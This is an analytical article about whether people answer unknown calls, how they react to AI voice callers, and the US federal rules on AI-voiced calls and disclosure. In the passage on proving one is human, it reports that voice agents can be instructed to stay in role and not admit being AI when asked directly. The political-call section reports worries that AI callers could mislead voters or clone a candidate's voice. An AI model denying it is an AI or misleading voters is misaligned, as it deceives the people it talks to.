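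Pew Research Center's *The Challenges of Contact Tracing as U.S. Battles COVID-19* (2020) reported a habit of not answering unknown callers. At the time, health officials were phoning people who might have caught the virus, usually from numbers those people had not saved. Few people had heard of voice cloning in 2020, so the habit must have other causes.

### How many people answer

*Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, uses a polling firm's online panel survey of 2,128 people aged 16 and over, conducted on 31 January and 1 February 2024. Among those who look at the number before answering their mobile, more than half said they at least sometimes answer when they don't recognise it. That share had barely changed since 2022, although cheap voice cloning had become available in the meantime.

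The same people sounded warier when Ofcom asked how likely they were to answer particular kinds of number. About a quarter said they were "very unlikely" to answer an unfamiliar UK mobile number, four in ten said this about a withheld number, and almost six in ten about an unfamiliar international one. When Ofcom showed them the digits of a made-up UK mobile number, at least a third chose "very unlikely". They knew no more about the caller, so the difference comes from how Ofcom asked the question.

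Wording makes an even bigger difference in two Russian polls from June 2026. *72% россиян не отвечают на звонки с незнакомых номеров* (Илюхин) reported a newspaper poll of 1,400 people in which 72% said they reject or ignore unknown numbers and 27% always answer. A week later, *Зумеры оказались самыми "устойчивыми" к звонкам с неизвестных номеров* (Белова) reported a survey by a company that sells a call-answering assistant, in which 32% flatly refused to answer, 38% usually answered and 30% decided case by case. People who decide case by case had no obvious place in the newspaper's poll, and most of them probably ended up in its 72%.

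Hiya, which sells caller identification to businesses, surveyed more than 12,000 people in the US, Canada and four European countries. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* reports that 14% answer an unrecognised number immediately, 28% reject the call and 41% wait to see whether the caller leaves a voicemail. Some of the other 17% may pick up after a few rings, so the company's conclusion that 86% don't answer unknown calls may be too high.

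| Survey | People surveyed | Result for unknown numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2020 | US adults | 80% don't generally answer |
| Ofcom, 2024 | 2,128 UK adults | More than half of mobile users answer at least sometimes |
| Hiya, 2026 (sells caller identification) | Over 12,000 in six countries | 14% answer immediately |
| Илюхин, 2026 (newspaper poll) | 1,400 in Russia | 27% always answer |
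| Белова, 2026 (call-assistant company) | Russia | 38% usually answer |

These figures can't show whether people have become less willing to answer, because each survey used a different question and sampled a different population. In all of them, only a minority of people answer every call.

Older people seem to be more cautious. In an earlier international survey by the polling company YouGov, 34% of people aged 55 and over said they never answer unknown numbers, compared with 19% of those aged 18 to 24. Even so, the phone was the costliest starting point for scams on people over 80 in the US complaint figures. This could be because fraudsters call older people more often, or because those who do answer have more savings to lose.

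### Numbers, warnings and blocking

More than 90% of the mobile users in Ofcom's survey at least sometimes decide whether to answer by looking at the number on the screen, though 82% of people also believed that scammers can fake a mobile number. Checking the number still makes some sense, because a fraudster posing as someone's sister has to know the sister's number, and most fraudsters who dial at random don't. A familiar number is therefore decent evidence that the caller isn't one of these fraudsters, but weak evidence that the caller isn't a fraudster who has researched the family.

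Among people who don't answer every mobile call, 68% said they didn't want to deal with marketing, spam or suspicious callers, 66% said they didn't want to speak to callers they don't recognise, and 30% said an important caller would leave a message. People could give up to three reasons.

The most common reaction to a suspicious call, once answered, is to hang up at once. Ofcom found that 55% of those who had received a suspicious call from a live person ever do this, while 21% ever ask questions to test the caller. Two-thirds of those who had received such a call on a mobile had blocked the number. Blocking stops a persistent salesman with one phone line but does little against a fraudster who spoofs a new number for each call, and it may also block calls from the number's real owner.

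Phone companies also put warnings on suspicious calls. Virgin Media O2 (2026), a British network, flags almost 100 million calls a month. About half of the people in Ofcom's survey said they would never answer a flagged call. Among the landline users who would at least sometimes answer one, 51% said they would worry about missing an important call.

Commsrisk's *10 Takeaways from Big UK Consumer Survey of Suspicious Calls and Messages*, an analysis of Ofcom's data, reports that 50% had answered a mobile call despite a fraud or spam warning and found that it was genuine. The 50% probably refers to people who sometimes answer such calls, since about half of all mobile users say they never do. It counts people who have had at least one wrong warning, so it does not show what share of warnings are wrong.

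Ofcom also asked 1,220 people about calls that had seemed genuine at first and then made them suspicious. The most common reason, given by 49%, was that the voice sounded like a recording. About three in ten said the caller sounded like a bot. People evidently treat an artificial voice as a sign of fraud, although a pharmacy's reminder may sound just as artificial. The question leaves out people who never suspected a good imitation, so the results can't show how often people miss an artificial voice.

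### How much fraud people think they meet

Kanishka Narayan, a UK technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that two in five phone users had received a suspicious call in the three months before February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Telephones*, 2026). He presented this as Ofcom's latest research on the scale of spoofing. According to Ofcom's *Technical Report* (2025), the survey asked 2,216 adults about their experience of suspicious calls and messages. People who answer a call can't see whether the number is false, so the figure measures how many found a call suspicious, not how many received a spoofed one.

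Surveys that ask about more than phone calls report higher figures. Kitson (2026), in *Consumers increasingly targeted by suspicious calls, texts and e-mails*, reports that 85% of Irish consumers encounter suspicious calls, texts, emails or online content at least once a month, based on a survey by the Irish banks' fraud awareness campaign.

Commsrisk found a sign that some people label calls suspicious more readily than others. In the 2024 data, 556 people reported a suspicious recorded call on their mobile and 350 reported one on their landline. If the two were unrelated, about 87 people would have reported both, but 136 did. The overlap could also occur because fraudsters have both of a person's numbers, particularly if they buy stolen customer records. Commsrisk thinks this explanation is less likely, but it is still possible, so the overlap is only suggestive.

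Hiya's *Survey* contains the least plausible of these figures, that 15% of consumers lost money to phone scams in the past year. That would be about 40 million adults in the US alone. Roughly 200,000 Americans told the FTC that they had lost money to impostors in 2025, by phone or any other channel. Even if only 4.8% of victims reported their losses to the FTC, there would be about 4 million victims. Counting other kinds of phone scam would close part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

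Virgin Media O2 found that 63% of Britons believe AI has made scams more dangerous. The belief is reasonable, but the company advertises its own scam warnings and so has an interest in that result. The figure also doesn't show how many people have heard an AI voice on the phone.

### What honest callers lose

If a clinic called 100 patients from a number they didn't know, and they behaved as Pew's respondents said they would, about 19 would pick up, 67 would check for a voicemail and 14 would do neither. The clinic could therefore reach most patients with an appointment reminder by voicemail. But a nurse may not want to leave a test result where family members can hear it, and a bank's voicemail asking a customer to call back can sound the same as a fraudster's.

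The earlier hang-up calculation valued an honest call at $10 on average, but the loss from missing one varies widely. A missed sales call does no harm, but a patient who misses a hospital's offer of an earlier operation may wait months longer. People who ignore every unknown number avoid having to decide whether to answer, but they occasionally miss something that matters. Sending a text first would help many honest callers because the recipient would expect the call, although fraudsters can send texts too.

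Telephone pollsters need people to answer, because they can't put their questions in a voicemail. In Pew's telephone polls, the response rate, which is roughly the share of sampled people who complete an interview, fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012 and 6% in 2018. To get 1,000 interviews, a pollster needs a sample of about 2,800 people at 36% and almost 17,000 at 6%. Cheap AI interviewers could make the extra calls affordable, but people would then have more unknown calls to ignore.

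A low response rate makes a poll wrong only when the people who respond differ from those who don't on the question being asked. A telephone poll about whether people answer unknown numbers would be an extreme case, because it would miss most of the people who don't answer them. Pew avoided this problem in 2020 by asking online.

### Restaurants and AI assistants

Restaurants and shops can't ignore unknown numbers, because new customers call from them. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the French restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 every morning to take bookings. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a call he took from a voice that sounded very human but slightly off. When he asked whether it was a bot, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again, but he found this unsatisfying because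 it didn't argue back.

The call appears to have been a real attempt to book a table. Strauss recognised an AI voice, confirmed it with a single question and turned the caller away for being an AI, and the caller's honesty would not have changed his mind.

Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants were also having difficulty with automated requests as Meta launched its Muse assistant in the UK. Faisal adds that the booking platform Resy banned bots after AI agents swarmed the restaurants that use it, and that some owners were going back to the telephone to keep bots out. That offers little protection, because AI agents can make phone calls too. In San Francisco, Barmann asks in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (2026) whether a person "with human fingers" can still get a sought-after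 table. This complaint is about fairness between diners, and disclosing that a caller is AI would not resolve it but would only help a restaurant act on it.

How much a business loses by hanging up on a caller depends on how busy it is. A restaurant with more callers than tables loses nothing, because another diner will take the table, but a hairdresser with few customers may lose the only booking of the afternoon.

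When Google's calling feature was new, Localogy's *Google Revisits the Lost Art of Calling Businesses For You* raised the possibility that small businesses would hang up on it or feel too busy or confused to deal with it. Search Engine Roundtable's *How The Google Ask For Me Feature Works* (2025) reported one user's view that such calls were hit or miss. Some businesses hung up on Muse, which led Meta to try human callers.

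Gemini's calling feature has been rolling out free in six countries since November 2026. In *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*, Rosenberg (2026) writes that he almost hung up on a caller whose voice was "a little too polite". He sells AI receptionists to small businesses, so he has a reason to tell owners that AI callers are worth answering. His advice not to hang up is right for a shop that needs the business, if the caller is what it claims to be.

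Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls* tells business owners that Google doesn't make unsolicited sales calls with an automated system, but that it may call to check their details, book a table or ask about prices. An employee who answers has to work out from the first few sentences which kind of call it is. If an unsolicited automated call claims to come from Google and offers advertising, the employee should conclude that it isn't genuine.

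### Attitudes to AI on the phone

People often dislike talking to an AI even when they made the call. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults by Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service. More than half had tried to avoid an automated agent, and 43.9% of those had shouted "human" or "person" at it. Only 13.6% trusted an AI with a complex request.

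Parloa may have been willing to publish such results because 85% of respondents also said they were likely to accept a system that solved their problem nine times out of ten, which is what Parloa wants its clients to buy. The most common top complaint was a bot that doesn't understand (25.9%), followed by long waits (22.8%). Much of the dislike therefore seems to be about bad service and might fade if the service improved.

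There is less survey evidence on whether people want to be told that a voice is AI-generated. Ofcom asked about displayed numbers, warnings and suspicious voices, but not about AI disclosure. Call records from Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists, give a hint of how people respond to disclosure. According to ANI's *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026), the company analysed more than 450,000 inbound calls to 503 AI receptionists and found lower hang-up rates for those that disclosed the AI. Hang-up rates were also lower when the greeting named the business or ended with a question, while the voice's gender and the greeting's length made no measurable difference.

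Upfirst didn't assign the greetings at random, and a business that takes care over its greeting may also attract more patient customers or do other things better. All of the AI's settings together explained only about 13% of the variation in hang-up rates, and most callers who hung up did so in the first few seconds. The callers had also chosen to ring that business, so they already knew who they were calling. Someone who hears a disclosure on an unexpected call doesn't already know who is calling and may react quite differently.

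### Having to prove that one is human

People also suspect real humans of being AI. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 conversations from an Indian crisis helpline between May 2024 and March 2025. These were WhatsApp text chats, not phone calls, and trained human counsellors conducted all of them without AI assistance. Using a language model, the researchers identified 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which a client asked whether the counsellor was an AI.

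The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, although the counsellors were human throughout. These are likely to be undercounts, because the researchers told the model to skip ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?", and other clients must have wondered without asking. The rise probably reflects growing familiarity with chatbots, as Shah and colleagues suggest, though their data can't rule out a change in who contacted the helpline.

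The researchers found no clear trigger for the suspicion in 601 of the 1,157 conversations (52%). They report this as 46.6% because they divide by the number of triggers recorded. In the other conversations, the counsellor had left a question unanswered (231 cases), repeated stock phrases (188), replied impersonally (161) or taken a long time to reply (110). Counsellors who handle several chats at once and follow safety scripts will do all of these things. The breakdown is rough, because the human readers who checked a sample often disagreed about what had triggered the question.

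Some of the suspicion was partly justified. Many chats open with automated messages about the helpline's policies, and clients may have been asking about those. The researchers also couldn't rule out that a few counsellors had secretly used AI to draft replies.

Of the suspicious clients, 250 (about 22%) clearly said they wanted a human, and two wanted an AI. Another 10 had mixed feelings, and the remaining 895 gave no clear preference. Most people who asked, then, did not explicitly refuse to talk to a machine. Some who objected were emphatic, and one begged the counsellor not to lie.

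Counsellors reassured 975 of the clients, usually by saying that they were human. The other 182 clients got a reply that steered back to their problems:

| Client's reaction | After reassurance | After avoiding the question |
|---|---|---|
| Less suspicious | 534 (55%) | 0 |
| Moved on | 269 (28%) | 87 (48%) |
| Kept pressing | 129 (13%) | 30 (16%) |
| Ended the conversation | 33 (3%) | 57 (31%) |
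| Became hostile | 10 (1%) | 8 (4%) |

Clients were about nine times as likely to leave when the counsellor avoided the question of whether they were a bot as when the counsellor reassured them. Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance gave markedly better outcomes, and there seems little reason for a human counsellor not to answer. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit. In 133 of the 182 cases of avoidance, the trigger was also a failure to answer the client's questions, compared with 76 of the 975 cases of reassurance. Many of the clients who left may already have been fed up. The two labels may also overlap, since a counsellor who ignores "Are you a bot?" has failed to answer a question.

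The reassurance these clients accepted was true, but it could have been given just as easily if it were false. One counsellor pointed a client to the helpline's website, which described its staff, but that shows only that the helpline employs people, not that one of them was typing.

Asking callers whether they are an AI is more informative when the answer is yes, as it was with Strauss's caller, because hardly any human would claim to be one. A denial is less informative. Professor Burgess, quoted by the Australian research centre ADM+S, explained that a company can instruct a voice agent to stay in role and steer the conversation back to the company's commercial aims, so the agent may struggle to identify itself even when asked directly. In the invented example of 100 unknown calls, 14 callers use an AI voice. If half of them admit it when asked, the other 7 and the 86 human callers will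 all say they are human. The chance that a caller who says this is an AI falls only from 14% to about 8%, and the chance of a scam may hardly change.

A human caller who is suspected of being a machine can do little more than deny it. The experiments on scam scripts found that people who read aloud in a flat voice came across as machines. In Ofcom's survey, 39% of the people who had become suspicious of a call blamed the way the caller talked, such as seeming to follow a script. Burgess compares the voice agent to call centre workers who make hundreds of calls a day and are told to stick to a script. These workers are the people listeners are most likely to mistake for software, and their employers often forbid the unscripted chat that might convince a listener that they are human.

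## United States federal rules on AI voices in calls

US federal law treats calls from AI callers and human callers differently, even when they sound alike. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), software needs a stranger's consent to ring their mobile and ask about an election, but a person usually doesn't. Congress passed the act in December 1991 in response to a growing number of telemarketing calls. Federal law doesn't require either caller to say whether a human or a machine is speaking.

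### Which calls need consent

The TCPA's consent rules depend on the technology and on the kind of phone line. Except in an emergency, callers need the consent of the person called to ring a mobile with an automatic dialling system or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. A separate provision covers artificial and prerecorded voices on home landlines. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that "automatic dialling system" covers only equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. Most companies and campaigns call from lists, so in practice the need for consent depends on whether the call uses an artificial or prerecorded voice.

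Ordinary business landlines fall outside both provisions, so Google's assistant can call a restaurant's landline to book a table without the restaurant's consent. A hairdresser who takes bookings on her mobile is a harder case, because the Act protects mobile numbers whatever their owners use them for. Google could argue that she consented by advertising the number for bookings, but a court might disagree.

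The kind of consent a caller needs depends on the purpose of the call. For sales calls, the FCC's rules require a signed written agreement, on paper or online, that clearly authorises sales calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice. The seller can't make signing a condition of buying anything. For other calls, consent needn't be in writing, and the FCC has long held that a patient who gives a clinic her number agrees to calls about her appointments unless she says otherwise.

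The FCC can also exempt calls from the consent requirement, and it has done so much more broadly for landlines than for mobiles. Noncommercial calls to home landlines, including political ones, have been exempt since 1992. Kelley Drye's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker*, a law firm's list of requests to the agency, records that the FCC re-examined its exemptions in December 2020. Callers may now make no more than three exempt calls to a landline in 30 days and must offer an automatic way to opt out. On mobiles, the exemptions cover narrow categories such as package deliveries, fraud alerts from banks and some health messages, and they apply only if the call is free to the recipient.

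As a result, callers can lawfully make more uninvited AI calls to people who rely on a landline than to people who have only a mobile. Older people are presumably more likely to rely on landlines.

### What the caller must say, and what a violation costs

Every message in an artificial or prerecorded voice must begin by stating who is responsible for the call, though a fraudster can lie about this. A business must give the name under which it is registered with the state, and all callers must provide a phone number during or after the message. Sales messages must also let the person opt out by speaking or pressing a key.

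A person who receives a call without the required consent can sue for $500, or for their actual loss if that is greater. The court can triple the amount if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. A solar panel company that made 10,000 AI sales calls without consent could owe $5 million, or $15 million if a court tripled it, even if no one lost money. Such sums give companies with assets a strong reason to keep records of consent, but they do little to deter fraudsters who can't be found.

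Many courts have held that private individuals cannot sue under the part of the Act that deals with identifying the caller, which leaves enforcement to the FCC and the states.

### The February 2024 ruling

On 2 February 2024, less than two weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC unanimously adopted a ruling that "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the TCPA includes AI technologies that resemble human voices. It announced the ruling on 8 February. The Act doesn't define "artificial" voice, so a company might otherwise have argued that it didn't cover software that composed its sentences during the call and spoke in a voice few people could tell from a human one.

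The FCC's ruling only placed AI voices under the rules that already covered recordings. A company with the right kind of consent can use an AI voice, and a campaign can still use one to call home landlines without consent. The ruling also didn't require anyone to disclose the AI. Many people took the ruling for a ban. Swenson (2024), in the Associated Press story *It seems like something from the far-off future*, reported that the FCC had "outlawed robocalls that contain voices generated by artificial intelligence". The consumer group Public Citizen thanked the agency for "outlawing AI voice-generated robocalls" in a statement headed *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*.

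The actual rule is a more useful guide than the belief that AI-voiced calls are banned, which could lead people to mistake a pharmacy's lawful reminder for a crime. A woman who knows that she never agreed to sales calls from a company can conclude that its AI-voiced sales call to her mobile is unlawful, though it may not be a fraud.

That clue depends on her remembering what she has agreed to, and people tick many consent boxes. A website that compares insurance prices may have collected her consent for dozens of companies she has never heard of. The FCC tried to stop this by requiring consent for one seller at a time. In January 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the requirement because it went beyond the "prior express consent" that Congress wrote into the Act.

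### The August 2024 proposal

FCC commissioner Anna M. Gomez, a Democrat, described AI in her statement on the February ruling as bringing both new challenges and opportunities to combat robocalls (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2024). Six months later, the agency proposed disclosure rules for companies and an exemption for people who need AI to speak.

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) defines an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses "computational technology or other machine learning" to process natural language and produce a voice or text. The definition would cover a fraudster's cloned voice reading out typed sentences. It would probably also cover an old text-to-speech system announcing the date of an appointment, because "computational technology" describes nearly all software.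 It would not cover a person reading a script that a language model wrote, since the voice is human. The FCC also asked whether it needed a definition, given that the Act already covers artificial voices.

The definition leaves out inbound calls. The TCPA applies only to calls that a caller makes or initiates, and the FCC didn't want to burden the automated customer service that companies already use widely. The proposal would therefore not cover a customer's call to her bank that an AI voice answers.

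For outbound calls, the proposal would require callers to state clearly, when asking for consent, that they intend to use an AI-generated voice or text. For sales calls, the written agreement would have to show that the person specifically agreed to AI-generated content. Large companies make many automated calls each day under consents they already hold, so the FCC asked whether those consents should remain valid, permanently or for a limited time. It also worried that separate consents might confuse people, who could receive AI calls they believed they had refused.

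The draft rule would add the other disclosure to the existing identification requirement at the start of each call, so that callers would give their name and "disclose whether the call uses an artificial intelligence-generated voice". Read literally, "whether" would require a company playing a recording of a human to announce that the voice was not AI. Every recorded message would then be labeled one way or the other, which would make silence less ambiguous. But the FCC may not have intended this, because its explanation mentions a disclosure only for AI calls.

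The FCC left open what form the disclosure should take, but suggested a special tone or an on-screen icon. A tone that sounded throughout the call would reach people who missed the first sentence, though they would have to learn what it meant. The FCC also asked whether people should be able to refuse a company's AI calls while still accepting its other robocalls.

The FCC proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use artificial voices in calls from the consent and identification requirements, as long as their calls contained no advertising or telemarketing. Under the ordinary rules, a man who has lost his speech to illness would need a friend's prior consent to call the friend's mobile using software that speaks his typed words in a clone of his old voice.

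The FCC would not ask callers for proof of disability, because it thought this might invade their privacy, and it would not limit the number of calls. It did ask whether scammers could abuse the exemption. They could claim it, but pretending to have a disability wouldn't make fraud lawful, so the harm would mostly be to honest users whose friends became more suspicious. A more awkward problem is that the Act allows exempt calls to mobiles only if the recipient doesn't pay for them. The FCC thought it unreasonable to expect disabled callers to check this every time, and asked whether phone companies could handle it.

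### What commenters wanted, and what happened next

The FCC asked commenters whether the new disclosure would add anything to caller identification. Industry associations thought it wouldn't, while consumer groups wanted it even from honest callers.

The National Consumer Law Center wanted to tie disclosure to consent because of how courts read the Act. The FCC's draft places the opening disclosure among the identification rules, where private lawsuits often fail. If a missing disclosure cancelled the consent instead, each person called could claim $500. This would give a debt collector with a large call list a far stronger incentive to disclose than the small chance of an FCC investigation.

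The comment period on the proposal closed in October 2024, and Brendan Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025. As of December 2026, the agency doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal or formally withdrawn it, so it is best described as pending. An agency can leave a proposal open for years without explanation, so it is difficult to tell whether the FCC is still working on it. Callers don't have to follow the proposal unless the FCC adopts a final rule.

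### The McLaughlin decision

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* weakened the FCC's control over how the TCPA is interpreted. A chiropractor had sued a drug distributor for sending unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was under way, the FCC decided that the Act didn't cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court treated this interpretation as binding, which removed many recipients from the case.

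Many courts had treated FCC rulings as binding because another law, the Hobbs Act, requires anyone directly challenging those rulings to go to an appeals court within a short deadline. In June 2025 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a district court hearing a TCPA lawsuit must interpret the TCPA for itself, respecting the FCC's view without being bound by it.

The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices is an interpretation of this kind, so a company sued over AI calls can now ask the judge to reject it. The company could argue that Congress had recordings in mind in 1991, not software that holds a conversation. That argument looks weak because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and judges who give priority to the statute's text should reach the FCC's conclusion on their own.

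The written consent rule is more vulnerable to legal challenge because the Act refers only to "prior express consent". In February 2026 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough even for prerecorded sales calls. That decision binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but sellers elsewhere would be unwise to rely on it.

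These cases also bear on the 2024 proposal. A rule requiring special consent for AI calls could fail for the same reason as the rule on consent for one seller at a time. Mandatory disclosure at the start of each call would have a stronger legal basis, since the Act expressly directs the FCC to set technical and procedural standards for systems that send artificial voice messages.

### Bills and foreign call centres

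Congress could add a disclosure requirement to the Act. The QUIET Act, which Representative Eric Sorensen introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would require robocallers that use AI to emulate a human to disclose the AI at the beginning of the call. It would also double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. The bill's wording is narrower than the FCC's definition and might not cover an obviously mechanical voice reading a reminder. That would be close to the exemption for simple notices that the National Consumer Law Center wanted.

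The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 Senate bill, responds to complaints about jobs moving abroad. It would require companies to tell customers where a call centre agent is and whether they are dealing with AI, and to let customers ask for a person in the US. It would therefore cover the inbound calls that the FCC's proposal omits. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

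In March 2026 the FCC published a proposal on foreign call centres, which is mainly about where agents work. Customers can learn little about a caller's honesty from knowing the agent's country, and a rule about location may also give companies a reason to replace foreign agents with software.

### The Federal Trade Commission's rules

The FTC regulates sales calls separately, under its Telemarketing Sales Rule. A telemarketer must promptly say who the seller is, that the call is a sales call, and what is for sale. The rule bans recorded sales messages unless the person has agreed in writing to receive them, and in March 2024 the FTC confirmed that its restrictions apply to AI voices. Companies that break the rule face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule covers only sales, so it doesn't apply to opinion polls or campaign calls.

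The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a government body or a business. A fraudster who claims to work for a bank breaks the rule whether the voice is a human's, a clone or a stock AI voice. The rule lets the FTC seek refunds and penalties in court.

The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government doesn't cover the impersonation of individuals, such as the call from someone posing as Sharon Brightwell's daughter, although the supposed lawyer who followed may have claimed to represent a firm. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals, partly because of voice cloning, but the extension doesn't seem to have taken effect. Taking money through fake family-emergency calls is already criminal fraud, so the extension would mainly give the FTC an easier way to recover the money.

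Neither FTC rule requires AI disclosure. A company whose AI caller claimed to be human could still face a complaint under the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, particularly if the lie helped make a sale. It would be much harder to punish a company whose caller simply didn't mention being an AI.

### The Club for Growth petition

While the disclosure proposal was pending, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, asked the FCC to loosen the consent requirement. It filed its petition on 31 August 2026, about nine weeks before the midterm elections. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes the requested exemption, which would let all political callers, not only Club for Growth, make noncommercial political calls to mobiles in an artificial or prerecorded voice, "including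 an AI-generated voice", without prior consent.

The group offered to accept the conditions that already apply to landline calls. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists these as a limit of three calls from the same caller to a line in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and a list of people who had asked not to be called again. The calls would also have to be free for the recipient. None of these conditions would require the caller to disclose the use of AI.

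Club for Growth's main argument was free speech. Its president, David McIntosh, wanted political speech to be treated the same as calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that talking to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as telling someone about a package.

Political calls to landlines are a better comparison than deliveries, because a person who gets a call about a parcel has usually ordered one. The News International's *US agency weighs easing rules on AI political robocalls to cellphones* (2026) reports that the group also relied on the landline comparison. Mobile owners once paid for each incoming call, which was a good reason to protect them more strictly, but most no longer pay this way. But people carry their mobiles everywhere, so an unwanted call can reach them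 at work or at a funeral.

The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in 2020, when the American Association of Political Consultants argued that the Act violated free speech because it let callers collecting government debts, but not campaigns, use robocalls to mobiles without consent. The court agreed that this favoured one kind of speech, but it struck out the exception for debt collectors and left the restriction on campaigns in place. Winning an argument about unequal treatment therefore doesn't guarantee political callers an exemption, although the case didn't decide whether the FCC's exemptions for deliveries and banks are fair.

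The consent requirement also doesn't stop a campaign from talking to voters, since volunteers can call mobile phones from a list. AI can hold the same conversations much more cheaply and in more languages. Club for Growth reasonably presented the languages as a benefit, since a campaign may have no volunteers who speak Vietnamese. But the cost of human callers is one of the few things that limits how many political calls people get.

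The group also argued that the change would make polls more accurate by helping pollsters reach more voters. Cheaper calls would produce larger samples, but they wouldn't correct for political differences between people who answer unknown numbers and people who don't.

Opponents focused on the number of calls. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, called the three-call limit meaningless because so many committees, campaigns and non-profits could each use it. Twenty groups could lawfully make 60 calls to the same voter in a month. Rouzer also objected that callers would have 10 days to act on a request to stop, so a voter who opted out on 24 October could keep getting calls until election day. This objection is weaker, since each caller would still be limited to three calls.

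Others worried about what the calls would tell voters. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice, and Common Dreams' *'The Risk Here Is Severe'* (2026) quotes him in its headline. Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said an AI caller could give voters wrong information or false promises without anyone intending to deceive them. Reporters could check the fake Biden call because everyone who got it heard the same words, but an AI caller can tell each voter something different, and unless the campaign records its calls, nobody else will know what it said.

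ABC News noted that some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied. But Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that the exemption would weaken a major deterrent. Anyone as determined as Kramer would probably ignore the consent requirement, so the deterrent matters more for campaigns that would mislead people but avoid breaking the law.

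The exemption would also have made deceptive calls harder for voters to spot. At present, a voter who never consented knows that a political call to her mobile in an AI voice is unlawful, so she has reason to distrust it. If such calls became legal, honest campaigns would make many of them, and deceptive ones would stand out less.

The FCC could have acted before the election, but final comments were due on 19 October, only 15 days before the vote. Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026) reported on 7 October that Gomez was urging the agency to reject the petition, but she was the only Democrat among three commissioners and couldn't have blocked it alone.

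An FCC spokesperson then told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move the petition towards an order and that asking for comments was routine, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The FCC notice partly supports the claim that the request was routine, because it also asks for comments on an unrelated petition about text messages. But that petition had been waiting since 21 May, while the FCC sought comments on Club for Growth's petition four days after receiving it, even though both had asked for expedited treatment.

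No order seems to have followed before the election on 3 November, so campaigns still needed consent for AI calls to mobiles. Both the petition and the disclosure proposal appear to remain undecided.

### Federal requirements in December 2026

The table shows what federal law requires for common kinds of call. State laws can require more.

| Call | Consent? | Caller identification? | AI disclosure? |
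|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales call to a mobile or home landline | Yes, in writing (spoken consent is enough in the Fifth Circuit) | Yes | No |
| AI political call or opinion poll to a mobile | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI political call or opinion poll to a home landline | No, up to three calls in 30 days | Yes | No |
| AI delivery notice or bank fraud alert to a mobile | No, if it is free to the recipient and meets the FCC's conditions | Yes | No |
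| AI booking call to a business landline | No | Yes | No |
| Inbound call that an AI answers | No | No | No |
| Sales call by a live person | No, unless the number is on the Do Not Call Registry | Yes | Does not apply |

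## Disclosure laws in US states and other countries

US federal law requires callers to identify themselves but not to disclose that they are machines. Several states and the European Union do require this disclosure, under different conditions. For example, software that phones a shopper in Maine may have to say it is an AI without being asked, while in Utah it can usually wait until the shopper asks.

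A disclosure law must specify what triggers the duty to disclose, which could be any use of an AI caller, a risk of misleading the listener, a direct question from the listener, or a recorded message. It must also specify when the disclosure is due, whether the company placing the call or the software's developer must make it, and who can penalize violations. A law can look strong on one of these points and still achieve little because of another.

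### California's three laws

California passed its first law on the subject, SB 1001, in 2018. It bans using a bot online to sell something or influence a vote if whoever uses it intends to mislead people about its artificial identity and so deceive them about what it tells them. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law doesn't seem to cover phone calls, because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* limits "bot" to an automated online account and "online" to public websites and apps. A prosecutor would also have to prove intent to deceive, which is hard when a company has simply not disclosed the bot.

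A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves as bots before any interaction, whatever its purpose, and to answer truthfully when asked. It kept the reference to online accounts, so it might not have covered phone calls either. LegiScan's *AB 410* (2025) records that a committee held the bill back that August.

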